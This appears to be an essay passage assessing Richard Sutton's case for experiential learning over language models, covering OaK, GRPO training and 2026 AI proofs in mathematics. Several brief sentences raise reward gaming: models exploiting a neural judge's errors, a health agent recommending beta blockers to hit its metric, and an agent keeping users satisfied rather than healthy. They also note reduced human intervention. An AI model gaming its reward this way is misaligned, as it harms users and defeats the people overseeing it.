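Something similar seems to help large networks. In *Understanding Deep Learning Requires Rethinking Generalization*, Zhang, Bengio and colleagues (2017) trained a network to sort small pictures into ten categories after shuffling the labels at random. It memorised every label, so it could fit the examples without learning anything about pictures. It could have memorised the correct labels in the same way, but when trained on them it also classified more than 85% of new pictures correctly. Sutton can answer that people chose the network's design, and that a preference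 which happens to suit photographs is not a method for generalising well. That objection is narrower and easier to defend than the claim that nothing in the algorithms makes networks generalise well.

The complaint also applies to every network trained by gradient descent, including AlphaZero. It is an argument for a better learning rule, not for learning from experience rather than text.

### Why both sides claim the bitter lesson

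Sutton's 2019 essay "The Bitter Lesson" favours methods that can use ever more computing power over methods that depend on human knowledge. Language models are hard to classify this way because pretraining does both. Larger networks trained on more text make smaller errors, and the improvement has been steady. Karpathy reports that researchers who build language models routinely ask whether an idea is "bitter lesson pilled", meaning that it will benefit from added computation, and assume that their models are. But the networks learn from text that people wrote. The builders of older systems typed in the rules of chemistry by hand, and although a language model picks them up from its training text, people still had to discover those rules and write them down.

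Sutton told Sequoia Capital that language models are both a positive and a negative example of the bitter lesson. In his view, they first allowed an enormous increase in useful computation, but the finite supply of text will eventually hold them back.

In *Will We Run Out of Data?*, Villalobos, Ho and colleagues (2024) estimated the usable stock of public human-written text at about 300 trillion tokens, the small pieces in which models read text. They expected developers to use all of it between 2026 and 2032. The stock is about 20 times the 15 trillion tokens used to train Llama 3, which Meta released in 2024. Training computation is roughly proportional to the number of weights multiplied by the amount of text, so making both 20 times larger would take 400 times the computation. If computation grew fourfold a year, developers would reach that level in a little over four years. Jin reports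 that Sutton said in July 2026 that many of the high-quality sources had already run out.

Companies can also train models on artificial text and simulated worlds. Sutton calls this a big mistake, because any simulation is tiny compared with the real world. Javed adds that people still have to decide which artificial data are good. To train a drone in simulation to navigate by echoes like a bat, you would first need experts who knew what to simulate, whereas a drone that learned from its own flights would not need them. The objection is reasonable for drones, but it can't apply to all simulation, since AlphaZero learned entirely from simulated games.

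Human work goes into the later stages of training too. Karpathy notes that people select the examples used after pretraining, and that engineers adjust the mix of reinforcement learning tasks. Companies also pay doctors and other experts large sums for worked examples. The researcher Beren Millidge compares this practice to the expert systems of earlier decades, whose builders tried to write down what specialists knew (quoted in Patel, 2025, *Thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)*). Sutton's essay warned about a similar approach. Karpathy considers language models "practically" in line with the bitter lesson, at least compared with most earlier systems. He treats the pure version, a simple algorithm that learns only from experience in the world, as an ideal to pursue, since nobody has one.

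People who build language models may worry more about the wasted computation than about the human data. Patel points out in his summary of Sutton's position that a language model does most of its computing after release, while people are using it, and learns nothing from that use. A method that learned all the time would make better use of the same chips.

Patel also asked why researchers couldn't begin with a language model and add learning from experience later. Sutton agreed that this was possible in principle, but said that historically, researchers who began with human knowledge got locked into it and were overtaken by those with truly scalable methods. He speculated that the reason was psychological. Javed gave Sequoia Capital a commercial reason. A new kind of learning would perform worse at first, and a large company with a successful product can't let its models get worse. Sutton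 sees the past eight years as an example of this lock-in. He told Jin in July 2026 that AlphaGo and AlphaZero had already shown what learning from simulated experience could do, and that the field then neglected it for human data. He was more hopeful about the recent turn towards agents.

Sutton's historical evidence is weaker than he suggests, because it rests mainly on Go. AlphaGo started from human games and lost to a system that didn't. But Patel observes that AlphaGo still played better than any person, and did so before the other system. Starting from human games didn't stop it from becoming superhuman, though the games stopped being useful later on.

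Patel borrows a comparison from Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI, who likened pretraining data to fossil fuels. The supply is finite, but societies needed fossil fuels to get from water wheels to solar panels, so coal was not a dead end even though something better eventually replaced it. The comparison would fail if the next step did not need language models, which is what Sutton expects.

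### What the strong and weak claims need

The weak claim requires only that text leaves out much of what a system will need to know. Sutton thinks it does because of what he calls the big world hypothesis, the idea that the world is far more complex than any mind in it, so nobody can teach an agent everything in advance. New employees, for example, become useful by learning what their own clients and colleagues want, rather than what people want on average.

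In an essay of December 2025, Patel recounted a dinner where a biologist told him that part of her work was looking at slides and deciding whether a dot was a macrophage, a type of immune cell, or only looked like one. An AI researcher there said it would be easy to train a network for that. Patel thought this missed the point, because each laboratory prepares its slides differently and every job is full of such small tasks. People are valuable because nobody has to build a training program for each task. He also noticed that AI companies were training their models on particular office programs, which would be pointless if they expected the models to learn on the job soon. His argument does not depend on how babies learn. Whether learning on the job requires changing a model's weights is a separate question.

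To support the strong claim, Sutton needs a reason why starting from text does harm. Pretraining lacks a goal, but developers can supply one later, and the way squirrels learn doesn't show that text does harm either. His complaint about gradient descent is a better argument. If Javed is right that new learning rules require a fresh network, today's models are the wrong starting point, but a laboratory could still train the new network on the same text. The case against text itself therefore rests mostly on the historical argument, which is a reason to expect language models to be overtaken eventually but gives little indication of how far they will get first.

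Sutton is not always as strict as he was with Patel. He told Sequoia Capital that prior knowledge and learning "should be friends". He expects the makers of future robots to copy the mind of an earlier robot and let it carry on learning, so he can't object to starting with knowledge, only to getting it from people. In a speech covered in The Decoder's *Turing Award winner Richard Sutton says pure generative AI can't do real science*, he listed Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent built on a language model, among the systems "capable of true creativity and true discovery", because running a program shows whether it works.

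At MIT in May 2026, Sutton said "we just have to see" whether an opposing approach will supersede language models, according to The Tech's *Richard Sutton talks vision for superintelligence in Dertouzos Lecture on May 13* (2026). Patel thinks a method that starts with no human knowledge will probably outperform them eventually, but he doubts that it will be the first to reach human level and suspects that language models may help to build it.

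## Sutton's alternative of learning everything from experience

Sutton has a design for the kind of method Patel describes, called OaK (Options and Knowledge). *The Alberta Plan for AI Research* (Sutton, Bowling and Pilarski, 2022) sets out a research programme of twelve steps, from simple learning rules to complete agents, and OaK is the eleventh. Researchers have tested some parts of OaK, but nobody has built all of it.

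### The four parts of the agent

A household robot is a convenient example. Suppose it has just arrived in a new home, and its reward goes up when someone gets a hot drink or a meal and down when it spills or breaks something. Under the Alberta Plan it would have four parts:

- Perception combines what the robot senses now with its summary of what came before, and produces a description of the current situation. The camera can't show that the kettle behind the robot boiled a minute ago, so perception has to keep track of that.
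- The policy chooses the next action, such as a small movement of the arm.
- The value function estimates future reward.
- The transition model is the robot's world model, and predicts rewards as well as situations.

MuZero had roughly the same parts, but its developers trained it in a simulator and then tested the finished program. Sutton wants the robot to learn and plan at every moment of its life, by the same rules throughout, with no separate training period. He and his colleagues call this temporal uniformity. They accept that there may be good reasons to depart from it, and treat it partly as a constraint that narrows the choice of designs.

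Perception, the policy and the value function have to keep up with the world, so they run at every time step. Planning, which uses the transition model to simulate what would happen, runs in the background. A robot must pull its hand back from a hot pan immediately, but it can take several minutes to work out how to make breakfast.

### The big world hypothesis

The big world hypothesis is also Sutton's reason for lifelong learning, since an agent's knowledge of such a complex world will always be a rough approximation. He told Sequoia Capital that the world is obviously more complex than any agent because it contains many other agents. Javed added that the world's two largest AI systems could never fully model each other because they would be equally complex.

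An agent that can't store everything may do better to adjust its approximation to the part of the world it is in. Suppose the robot uses a single number to predict how many cups of tea the household will want each day, and the right number switches between 2 and 6 every 90 days. If the number must stay fixed, the best choice is 4, which gives a squared error of 4 every day. If the robot instead moves it a tenth of the way towards the right number each day, the average squared error falls to about 0.9. A second number, for the season, would remove the error. But on Sutton's view, a real agent has far too few numbers to represent every such difference in the world.

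The premise is hard to deny, but it isn't enough to support Sutton's conclusion. Chess also has far too many positions for AlphaZero's network to represent exactly, yet a network that had stopped learning, combined with search, beat Stockfish. Homes and workplaces, unlike chess, do change. How much an agent loses by not learning after training depends on how quickly its surroundings change and how far they differ from the ones it trained in, and the hypothesis doesn't quantify either.

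### How OaK turns experience into plans

A robot that sends its motors ten commands a second sends 3,000 in five minutes, so it could never plan breakfast by imagining every command. People plan in larger units, such as "boil the kettle", and Sutton wants the agent to discover such units for itself. He calls them options, and each consists of a way of behaving and a rule for when to stop. The idea goes back to Sutton, Precup and Singh (1999), who extended reinforcement learning to courses of action that take varying amounts of time.

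An abstract for one of Sutton's lectures, published by MIT's computer science laboratory, CSAIL, breaks the process into five steps. It starts with a feature, an aspect of the situation that perception can pick out, such as hot water in the kettle. The robot finds such features itself by trying many combinations of what it senses and keeping those that help it predict reward. Hot water is a good candidate because its value varies. It usually leads to a reward at breakfast but leads to nothing at midnight. If its value never changed, the robot could learn it once and wouldn't need to plan around it.

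The robot then sets itself the subproblem of getting hot water. Sutton, Machado and colleagues (2022), in *Reward-Respecting Subtasks for Model-Based Reinforcement Learning*, argue that a subproblem should take the agent's ordinary rewards into account. They score an attempt roughly like this:

score = rewards along the way + estimated value of the final situation + bonus for the feature

The bonus reflects how much the feature is worth when it is useful, so the robot can practise at midnight a skill it will need at breakfast. Suppose the bonus is 6. Rushing across the kitchen with a full kettle loses 3 points to spills on average, and walking carefully loses 1. Other things being equal, rushing scores 3 and walking carefully scores 5. If the subproblem had rewarded only getting hot water as soon as possible, the robot would have learned to rush.

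The robot learns by trial and error to fill the kettle, carry it carefully, switch it on and stop when the water boils. This learned behavior is its option. The robot also learns a model of what the option leads to, which leaves out all the movements in between. The model predicts that about four minutes after starting, the robot will be standing beside a kettle of hot water and will have lost about 1 in reward.

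The last step is planning. One morning the coffee machine is broken, and the robot's value function puts the situation at only 2. But it puts hot water at breakfast time at 6, and the model predicts that getting there will cost 1, so the situation ought to be worth at least 5. Planning raises the estimate from 2 towards 5 and makes the robot more likely to reach for the kettle, although it has never made breakfast without coffee before. In symbols, leaving out the discount on later rewards, planning moves the value of a situation s towards

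the highest r + V(s′) over all available options

where r is the reward the model predicts during the option and s′ is the situation it predicts at the end.

OaK then adds feedback. Suppose the robot has also learned an option for making the fridge light come on. If no plan ever uses it, the agent should delete the option, its model and its subproblem, and try a different feature. It should keep the options that prove useful.

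Engineers could write down "hot water" and "boil the kettle" in advance, but Sutton thinks they would never finish the list. "You have to be able to get more complex [at runtime]," he said in the MIT lecture, The Tech (2026) reports. Javed gave Sequoia Capital the example of elite athletes, who have concepts that nobody could have given them at the start. These concepts are for very specific things they do with their bodies, which they call by odd names of their own or sometimes don't name at all.

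### Which steps work

An abstract of Sutton's 2025 talk at a large AI conference, NeurIPS's *The Oak Architecture*, adds a requirement that runs through the whole design. Every weight should have its own step size, and the agent should learn the step sizes as well as the weights. The state of the five steps, plus the feedback, is roughly this:

| Step | What exists | What is missing |
|---|---|---|
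| Create features | Methods that keep adding random new units to a network and let training test them | A good way to propose useful features and decide which old ones to drop |
| Pose subproblems | A formula, once someone has chosen the features | An automatic choice of features that works in a large world |
| Learn options | Standard reinforcement learning methods, tested in small grids | Reliable lifelong learning in large networks |
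| Learn models of options | Standard methods, tested in small grids | Much experience with anything larger |
| Plan | A standard planning method, tested in small grids | A way to choose which situations to think about, and to plan well with rough models |
| Discard what is useless | An outline | A working method for the whole loop |

In the Alberta Plan, Sutton and colleagues describe perception as perhaps the least understood of the agent's four parts, because nobody knows how an agent should learn a summary that is most useful to the other three.

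The grid experiments suggest that the middle steps can speed up planning or slow it down, depending on which option is used. In the simplest experiment, Sutton and colleagues used a grid of two rooms joined by a doorway. The agent earned 1 for reaching a goal in the second room and lost 1 for every step it took through a patch of the first. An option for reaching the doorway that took these rewards into account led the agent around the patch, and planning with it was much faster than planning one move at a time. Another option took the shortest path to the doorway, straight through the patch, and planning with it was slower than planning with no option at all.

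The size of the bonus also matters. With a bonus of 100 instead of 1, even the reward-respecting option took the shortest path. The agent discounted later rewards by 1% per step, so delaying a bonus of 100 by one step reduced the return about as much as a step through the patch.

A second grid had four rooms, and the agent's moves went in the wrong direction a third of the time. Planning was again faster with reward-respecting options than with options produced in three other ways. Planning without options eventually caught up and finished with a slightly higher estimate than any of them, but that difference may not mean much because the estimates were the agent's own.

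These results support the idea of reward-respecting subproblems. They provide little evidence about whether an agent could find its own abstractions, because the researchers themselves chose the doorways as features. The researchers also ran the steps one after another, whereas OaK is supposed to run them all at once and let the results of planning change the features.

The Alberta Plan was meant to cover five to ten years from 2022. In 2026 Sutton told Sequoia Capital that the plan's second step, continual deep learning, was almost the most important because it would unlock everything else. He said he hoped to achieve it in the next couple of years. The blogger galtay, who summarised Sutton's 2025 talk on OaK at a reinforcement learning conference, wrote that it felt like someone explaining exciting ideas that they "haven't totally worked out yet", which still seems fair.

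### A milder version with David Silver

OaK would replace much of how AI systems learn today, but Sutton has also co-written a proposal that is more accommodating of current methods. In *Welcome to the Era of Experience*, Silver and Sutton (2025) divide recent AI into two eras. In the era of simulation, programs like AlphaZero mastered closed problems with exact rewards. In the era of human data, language models became far more general but lost the ability to discover knowledge for themselves. Silver and Sutton expect an era of experience to combine the strengths of both.

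In this third era, agents would operate over long streams of experience instead of short conversations, and would act through software, instruments and machines as well as text. They would also plan by predicting the effects of their actions. A health assistant could track someone's sleep and exercise through a wearable device for months, predict what would happen if it recommended a local gym, and correct its predictions afterwards.

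The strongest part of the paper is about rewards. Developers often train a language model on the judgement of people who read an answer and decide whether it looks good. The model then has no incentive to find a strategy that is better than the judges realise, because they will mark it down. Silver and Sutton want "grounded" rewards, which depend on what happens after the agent acts. These rewards can still be human opinions, as long as they are about the result. For a cake recipe, they would ask the person who ate the cake instead of an expert who had only read the recipe.

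Their main example of the new era is AlphaProof, a theorem-proving program from Google DeepMind. It started with about 100,000 formal proofs written by people and generated 100 million more by working with a proof checker. This is impressive evidence for learning from experience, but because AlphaProof started with human proofs, it doesn't show that an agent would do as well without them.

In the paper, Silver and Sutton are much less critical of language models than Sutton was with Patel five months later. They allow an agent to use a language model's reasoning when it plans, and in a footnote they count adapting within a conversation, with no change to the weights, as a way of learning from experience. They also believe that today's technology, with well-chosen algorithms, is already a strong enough foundation. By July 2026 Sutton was calling current deep learning methods "weak and inefficient"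 and demanding "fundamentally new ideas", according to The Decoder's *Turing Award winner Rich Sutton founds Oak Lab to build AI agents*. On the 2025 view, a company could take an existing model, give it tools and measurable goals, and let it run for months, whereas on the 2026 view it would need better learning rules first.

### Oak Lab and Ineffable Intelligence

Oak Lab, based in Toronto, takes the stricter view that an agent should learn from each moment as it comes, without storing the data and going over it again. Its goal is an agent with a trillion weights that learns and plans in real time on 20 watts, the power a brain uses.

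Oak Lab's first research post is about telling signal from noise. Suppose the household robot predicts when its owner will get up, using the alarm setting and the number of cars outside. Ordinary gradient descent corrects both weights after every error, so chance patterns in the traffic keep disturbing the prediction. An older algorithm of Sutton's, called IDBD, gives each weight its own step size, which grows if the corrections to that weight keep pointing in the same direction and shrinks if they keep cancelling out. The traffic weight would soon almost stop changing. The lab's NetworkIDBD extends this method to neural networks. The Next Web's *The father of reinforcement learning is leaving Carmack to build his own* reports that, in the lab's tests, NetworkIDBD learned the real pattern despite noise that kept ordinary gradient descent from finding it. This is progress on the step sizes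 that OaK needs, but it doesn't address how to discover options.

The power target depends on hardware as well as algorithms. Javed told Sequoia Capital that with current technology, just storing a trillion weights in memory would probably take more than 20 watts, but that the goal could be realistic in five to ten years. Sutton calculates that if efficiency doubles every 18 months, it will improve a hundredfold in ten years, so an agent that needs 2,000 watts today would then need 20. At that rate, efficiency would improve only tenfold in five years, so an agent would have to run on 200 watts now to meet the earlier date. Javed thinks that with the right algorithm, an agent could already use less than 2,000 watts.

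David Silver's London company, Ineffable Intelligence, is pursuing a purer version of this approach. Silver wants to build what he calls a superlearner, a system that discovers all knowledge through its own experience, from basic movements to intellectual breakthroughs, with no pretraining or human data. Huang and Lin announced in *Partnering with Ineffable Intelligence* that their firm, Sequoia Capital, was backing the company. AlphaGo Zero is still the best evidence for Silver's plan.

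Ineffable is a better test than Oak Lab of whether human text is unnecessary, because Javed accepts pretraining. If a superlearner worked out much of science on its own, that would show human text is unnecessary. A failure would be harder to interpret, because the learning rules might be at fault or the agent might have had too little experience.

Learning from experience can also include learning from human data. Silver and Sutton point out that a dog learns entirely from experience, but people are part of that experience. Javed likewise expects agents to learn from human culture when they come across it. An agent that decided to read through a library would take in much the same text as a language model does in pretraining, with the advantage that it could choose what to read next and test what it had read.

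### Time, rewards and the lack of results

An agent that learns from the real world can gather experience only as fast as events happen. Waymo's self-driving system has covered more than 200 million real miles and billions of simulated ones, the equivalent of hundreds of human lifetimes, and can still inexplicably drive in circles, according to Transformer's *Scaling works. These researchers are betting billions it isn't enough*. Even in the two-room grid, where the best route to the goal took 18 moves, the agent needed about 20,000 steps of random wandering before its model of the doorway option was good enough for near-optimal planning. A household robot can learn from spilling water a hundred times, but some mistakes, such as setting fire to the kitchen, are too harmful to make even once.

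Sutton and Javed answer that the agent should practise in its imagination, using a model it has learned. Javed told Sequoia Capital that agents should learn from simulators, "but simulators they make themselves". When engineers build a simulator for a self-driving car, they have to find and fix its errors, whereas an agent can correct its learned model whenever a prediction fails. There is some evidence that such practice helps. Lo, Roice and colleagues (2024) found that planning in a simplified, abstract version of a problem made several kinds of learner significantly faster.

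This would reduce the amount of real experience an agent needs, but time would probably still matter, since the model itself has to come from real experience. Silver and Sutton note that trials for a new drug take time, however capable the AI that designed it. They present this as a possible safety benefit, because such delays could slow AI that improves itself. The delays would also slow an agent that had to learn medicine from its own trials, while a language model can read the results of trials that people ran decades ago.

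Someone has to decide what a health assistant should be rewarded for. Resting heart rate tends to fall as people get fitter, but it also falls when they take beta blockers, so an assistant rewarded only for lowering it might recommend the pills. Silver and Sutton propose a second network that turns the user's goal into a reward. If someone asks to get fitter, the network might combine heart rate, sleep and step count. The user's later feedback would adjust the combination, so a little human input could guide a great deal of independent learning.

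That is a sensible way to catch mistakes the user notices, but it works less well for harm that shows up years later or that the user never connects with the advice. An agent whose reward ultimately depends on satisfaction could also learn to keep people satisfied instead of healthy. Silver and Sutton compare their scheme to the way people set goals for one another and revise them when someone games the system, and they admit that it guarantees nothing. They also expect people to have fewer opportunities to intervene, because such agents would act on their own for long periods.

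The lack of results is the most serious objection. Language models can already do useful work in hundreds of fields, and no agent built on Sutton's plan has shown a comparable range. He told Sequoia Capital that the field had no instances of an agent learning a model and then planning with it, though he allowed that someone might find a counterexample, and MuZero is one. Javed immediately narrowed the claim to planning with abstractions that the agent discovered itself, which is easier to defend because MuZero planned one move at a time. But the narrower claim means that, according to OaK's own designers, nobody has yet demonstrated the ability at its centre.

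Apart from the commercial pressures on large companies, Javed's explanation is that other research groups don't try the approach because they don't believe it can work. This may well be true, and neural networks also spent years out of favour, but researchers would also avoid an approach that was never going to work. OaK could answer the objection without matching a language model. It would be good evidence if a single agent found its own features in a dozen unfamiliar video games, learned the last game much faster than the first and could still play the first afterwards. Such an agent wouldn't need a trillion weights.

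## Language models trained by reinforcement, and what mathematics shows

Language models have many results to compare with OaK's. The most impressive are in mathematics, where an automatic check can supply the reward. In 2026, language models proved the unique games conjecture, refuted the Exponential Time Hypothesis and, with a mathematician's guidance, proved the Riemann hypothesis. These results are the strongest evidence for the current method of pretraining followed by reinforcement learning.

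### Training with verifiable rewards

The clearest public account of this training comes from the Chinese company DeepSeek. In *DeepSeek-R1*, Guo, Yang and colleagues (2025) took a language model that had only been pretrained and gave it problems with checkable answers, mainly in mathematics and programming. They showed it no worked solutions and told it only to write out its reasoning before answering. A program rewarded the model when its answer was correct or its code passed test cases, and also when it kept to the required format. The researchers chose not to use a second neural network as the judge, because a model can learn to exploit a judge's mistakes.

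DeepSeek called the resulting model DeepSeek-R1-Zero. The name recalls AlphaGo Zero, which was trained without human games, but DeepSeek's model had already been trained on an enormous amount of human writing.

The learning rule, group relative policy optimization or GRPO, comes from the company's earlier *DeepSeekMath* (Shao, Wang and colleagues, 2024). The model writes several answers to the same problem, and each answer gets a weight that depends on how it compares with the others:

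weight = (reward − mean reward) / standard deviation of the rewards

Suppose the model writes eight answers. Two are right and earn a reward of 1, and the other six earn 0. The mean reward is 0.25, and the standard deviation of the rewards, which measures their spread around the mean, is 0.433. Each right answer gets a weight of (1 − 0.25) / 0.433 = +1.73, and each wrong one gets (0 − 0.25) / 0.433 = −0.58. Gradient descent then makes every token of the right answers more probable and every token of the wrong ones less probable, in proportion to these weights. Other terms in the rule limit how much the model changes at once.

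If only one of the eight answers had been right, its weight would have been +2.65, so a rare success on a hard problem influences the model more than one of many successes on an easy one. If all eight had been wrong, every reward would have equalled the mean, and the model would have learned nothing. The training problems therefore have to be ones that the model solves only some of the time.

The group's average partly replaces a value function, since it estimates how well the model is likely to do on that problem. But it doesn't show which steps deserve credit. If a right answer contains three wrong turns that the model later corrected, training reinforces the wrong turns too. Karpathy complained about this to Patel and compared it to sucking supervision through a straw. Sutton developed temporal-difference learning to solve this kind of problem, so he could fairly call GRPO a crude form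 of reinforcement learning.

On the 2024 AIME, a difficult mathematics competition for American high-school students, the model's accuracy with one attempt per problem rose from 15.6% to 71.0% during training. When the researchers took the most common of 64 answers, accuracy reached 86.7%. The model's answers grew from hundreds of tokens to thousands, and it increasingly went back over its steps and tried other approaches, although the reward didn't specifically encourage this. The reward also didn't depend on readability, and the model often mixed languages in the middle of an argument. For the version meant for the public, DeepSeek added a stage of training on readable examples.

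### Does the training add new abilities?

Soon afterwards, Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025) questioned whether this kind of training teaches a model anything new. In *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs Beyond the Base Model?*, they compared trained models with their base models, the pretrained models that the training started from, and let both try each problem many times.

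A test that allows only one attempt can miss an ability that a model has. A model that solves a problem 5% of the time will usually fail on a single try, but over 64 independent tries its chance of at least one success is 1 − 0.95⁶⁴, or about 96%. If reinforcement learning raises the 5% to 90%, the model will score much higher on a one-attempt test, even though it could already solve the problem before the training.

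The trained models solved more problems when given one attempt at each, as everyone expected, but the base models caught up and then overtook them when given dozens or hundreds. On one set of science and mathematics questions, a base model with 32 billion weights was about 9 percentage points ahead after 128 attempts. The researchers also found that the base models already gave a reasonable probability to the trained models' solutions.

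Training can raise a model's average score while reducing the number of problems it can solve. For example, a base model might solve each of two problems 5% of the time. If training strengthens a style of reasoning that suits only the first problem, the model might then solve that one 90% of the time and never solve the second. Its average on a single attempt would rise from 5% to 45%. But given 64 attempts at each problem, the base model would probably solve both and the trained model only one.

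If reinforcement learning only selects among solutions the base model could already produce, pretraining limits what the model can solve, and Sutton's worry that researchers get locked into human knowledge looks more justified. Yue and colleagues got past this limit by training a model on a stronger model's solutions, but that doesn't explain how the stronger model came to produce them.

One reply is that a model given many attempts can also reach the right answer by guessing. Every AIME answer is a whole number from 0 to 999, so even random guessing would find it about 64% of the time in 1,024 attempts. In *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs*, Wen, Liu and colleagues (2025) counted an attempt only if another model judged the reasoning correct as well as the answer. On AIME problems, the trained model then stayed ahead however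 many attempts they allowed. This weakens the original finding but doesn't refute it, because Yue and colleagues read some of the base models' solutions to hard problems and found valid reasoning. They also saw the same pattern in programming, where passing the tests by luck is hard.

Another reply is that the training was too short. In *ProRL*, Liu, Diao and colleagues (2025) trained a small model for more than 2,000 steps on 136,000 problems from several fields, including logic puzzles. On some puzzles, the trained model nearly always succeeded where the original model failed on every attempt. The gains were largest on tasks where the original model was weakest. On tasks it already did well, the range of problems it could solve sometimes shrank after training, as Yue and colleagues had found. The original model had already learned from DeepSeek-R1's solutions, so the experiment doesn't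 compare reinforcement learning with pretraining alone.

Controlled experiments help clarify what "new" could mean here. Yuan, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *From f(x) and g(x) to f(g(x))*, taught a model invented operations on strings of letters, one at a time, and then rewarded it for correctly applying two in a row. It learned to apply combinations it hadn't practised, and then longer chains than any in its training. Supervised training on the same problems didn't have this effect. Zhang, Neubig and Xiang Yue (2025), in *On the Interplay of Pre-Training, Mid-Training, and RL on Reasoning Language Models*, controlled all of a model's training data from the start. They found real gains from reinforcement learning when the problems were slightly beyond what the model could already do and pretraining had included at least a little of the relevant material.

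So reinforcement learning can build new skills, but it builds them from parts that pretraining supplied. For long tasks, it also matters much less in practice whether training adds an ability or brings out one the model already had. Suppose a proof takes 200 steps and a base model gets each one right 80% of the time. The model can already do every step, but it will produce the whole proof about once in 2 × 10¹⁹ attempts, which in practice means never. If training raises the rate to 99% per step, the model will succeed about once in seven attempts.

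### The open problems of 2026

Open problems largely avoid Sutton's objection that nobody knows what was in a language model's training data, because no text contains the solution.

On 6 October 2026 OpenAI released 722 manuscripts on 372 open problems, all produced by one internal model. Dent (2026), in *OpenAI just posted hundreds more results on major math problems*, reports that most of the results came from a single prompt to a single agent. The average result took as much computation as three hours of ChatGPT Pro thinking, according to OpenAI's *Sharing AI progress in mathematics*. Leech, Fraser and Grietzer (2026), in *On mass-produced math*, very roughly estimate that this computation cost $100 to $1,000 per result. They also note that most of the results were general proofs or disproofs, and only 21% were counterexamples, which a system can sometimes find by searching through cases.

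The complexity theorist Lance Fortnow picked out several results from his field in *Open No More* (Computational Complexity, 2026). They include a proof of the unique games conjecture, which concerns how hard it is to find even approximate solutions to certain puzzles, and a way to multiply two n-by-n tables of numbers in about n²·²⁵ steps. He thought that if the proofs held up, his field had advanced more in 24 hours than in the previous three decades.

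The model succeeded on fewer than one in ten of the roughly 4,000 problems OpenAI gave it. OpenAI classed 27% of those successes as special cases of the original problem. About 42% came with a complete proof in Lean, a programming language that lets a computer check every step of a proof. By 10 October, OpenAI had withdrawn three proofs and repaired 14 others, which Leech and colleagues consider normal for work at this level.

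Later that month, models at OpenAI and Anthropic independently refuted the Exponential Time Hypothesis, which concerns a problem called 3-SAT. This is the problem of deciding whether any choice of true and false values satisfies every condition in a list, where each condition has three variables, such as "A or B or not C". Trying every choice for n variables takes 2ⁿ steps. Researchers knew faster methods, but their running time still grew exponentially. Impagliazzo and Paturi conjectured in 1999 that this was unavoidable and that, for some fixed number c above zero, every algorithm needs at least 2^(c × n) steps.

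Fortnow explains in Computational Complexity's *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026) that OpenAI's algorithm needs only about

2^(n × log log n / √log n)

steps, leaving out constant factors. As n grows, the number that multiplies n in the exponent shrinks towards zero, so it eventually falls below any c. It does so very slowly. With logarithms to base 2, it is still about 1 for a thousand variables, which is no better than trying everything, and it reaches 0.13 only when n is a number with about 3,000 digits. The algorithm therefore has little practical use, but it overturns an assumption on which researchers had based many other results.

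Anthropic's model found the core algorithm on 16 October with no human input, after writing 14 million tokens, about as much text as a hundred long books. Anthropic's researchers then worked with Claude on the presentation, as they explain in *A 2^o(n) Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (2026). Both companies' proofs have Lean versions. Within days, the computer scientists Ryan O'Donnell and Shiva Kintali posted simpler proofs, so people can follow this argument as well as check it.

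### The Riemann hypothesis

The Riemann hypothesis is about how regularly the prime numbers occur. There are about 37.6 billion primes below a trillion, and a smooth formula predicts that count with an error of only about 38,000. In 1859, Bernhard Riemann connected such errors to the points where the zeta function equals zero. If the hypothesis is true, all the important zeros lie on a single line, and the error never grows much faster than the square root of the number you count up to.

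In August 2026 an Anthropic employee asked Claude to try to prove it. Claude failed, but Anthropic's *Learning more about Claude's mathematical capabilities* (2026) reports that Claude improved a longstanding bound on the share of zeros that lie on the line. On 20 November Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at the company, released a full proof made with Claude.

Alpöge's part in the proof was much larger than anyone's in the October results. *No. 035* (Torres, 2026), a guide to the first reactions, cites a description of months of repeated, expert-guided work. Alpöge says he wanted to combine two ideas already present in a simplified setting, and guided the work from there to the right analogous situation. He says Claude "far outpaced me near the finish line" (quoted in Mowshowitz, 2026, *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis*). His timeline begins with a result from OpenAI's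 October release. Quanta Magazine's *Transformation* notes that this proof, unlike other recent AI results, seems to have required the expertise of the person guiding it. It is hard to know what made the difference between August and November, since Alpöge's guidance, OpenAI's new results and possible improvements to Claude would all have helped.

He released the proof only as Lean code, some 17 million lines of it. A day later, the Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) certified it after four checks:

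- The formal statement really is the Riemann hypothesis. It was already part of Mathlib, a shared library of formal mathematics, and experts had examined it carefully.
- The code compiles without errors, as dozens of people confirmed.
- The theorem that the code proves is exactly Mathlib's statement. Two independent tools compared them.
- Every step is valid. Several proof checkers accepted the proof, including some that outsiders had written in other programming languages.

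On 25 November Luke Sernau, working with colleagues at Anthropic and with Claude, posted a version of about 76,000 lines. Rubinstein reports in *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* that it also passed.

The Association for Human Mathematics' *AHM Statement on the Announced Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) objects that no mathematician can be fully certain the proof is correct, and that no person can claim to understand it. The objection about correctness is weak after so many independent checks, but the one about understanding is much stronger. Rubinstein has been writing an explanation of the proof in ordinary mathematical language with the help of three AI systems. By 22 November it had reached 265 pages and still relied on thirteen statements it didn't fully prove.

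Just before the announcement, a forecast on the prediction site Metaculus put the proof at around 2035, although Mowshowitz points out that many forecasters don't keep their numbers up to date. P versus NP, which asks in effect whether every problem whose solutions can be checked quickly can also be solved quickly, is still open. In Computational Complexity's *Uneasy Lies the Head that Wears the Crown* (2026), Fortnow advises readers not to expect AI to settle it soon.

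### What this means for Sutton

In June 2026, before most of these results, Sutton said in a speech called "AI Creativity and Discovery" that generative AI trained by supervised learning cannot make novel discoveries. Pretraining is supervised learning in this sense, but GRPO isn't, because the model produces its own answers and learns which ones work. Sutton's claim therefore doesn't cover a model trained by reinforcement. He made an exception for Claude Code because it can test its programs by running them, and a model that tests its proofs in Lean would qualify for the same reason.

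The mathematical results therefore don't refute the speech, which is a good argument against relying on imitation alone. But they show that the speech rules out little, since few developers still rely on imitation alone. Leading language models have been trained with reinforcement learning as well as pretraining for some time.

It is also unclear how much reinforcement learning contributed. With its October results, OpenAI published ten of its prompts, ten summaries of the model's reasoning, and figures for computation and attempts, but these don't show how OpenAI trained the model.

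Sutton's remark to Patel that mathematics is more like planning than like learning about the world has held up better. A proof checker can easily apply the rules of logic millions of times without making mistakes. No comparable tool can show how a patient will respond to a new drug. The results in mathematics are therefore weaker evidence of what AI can do in medicine or business than their difficulty might suggest.

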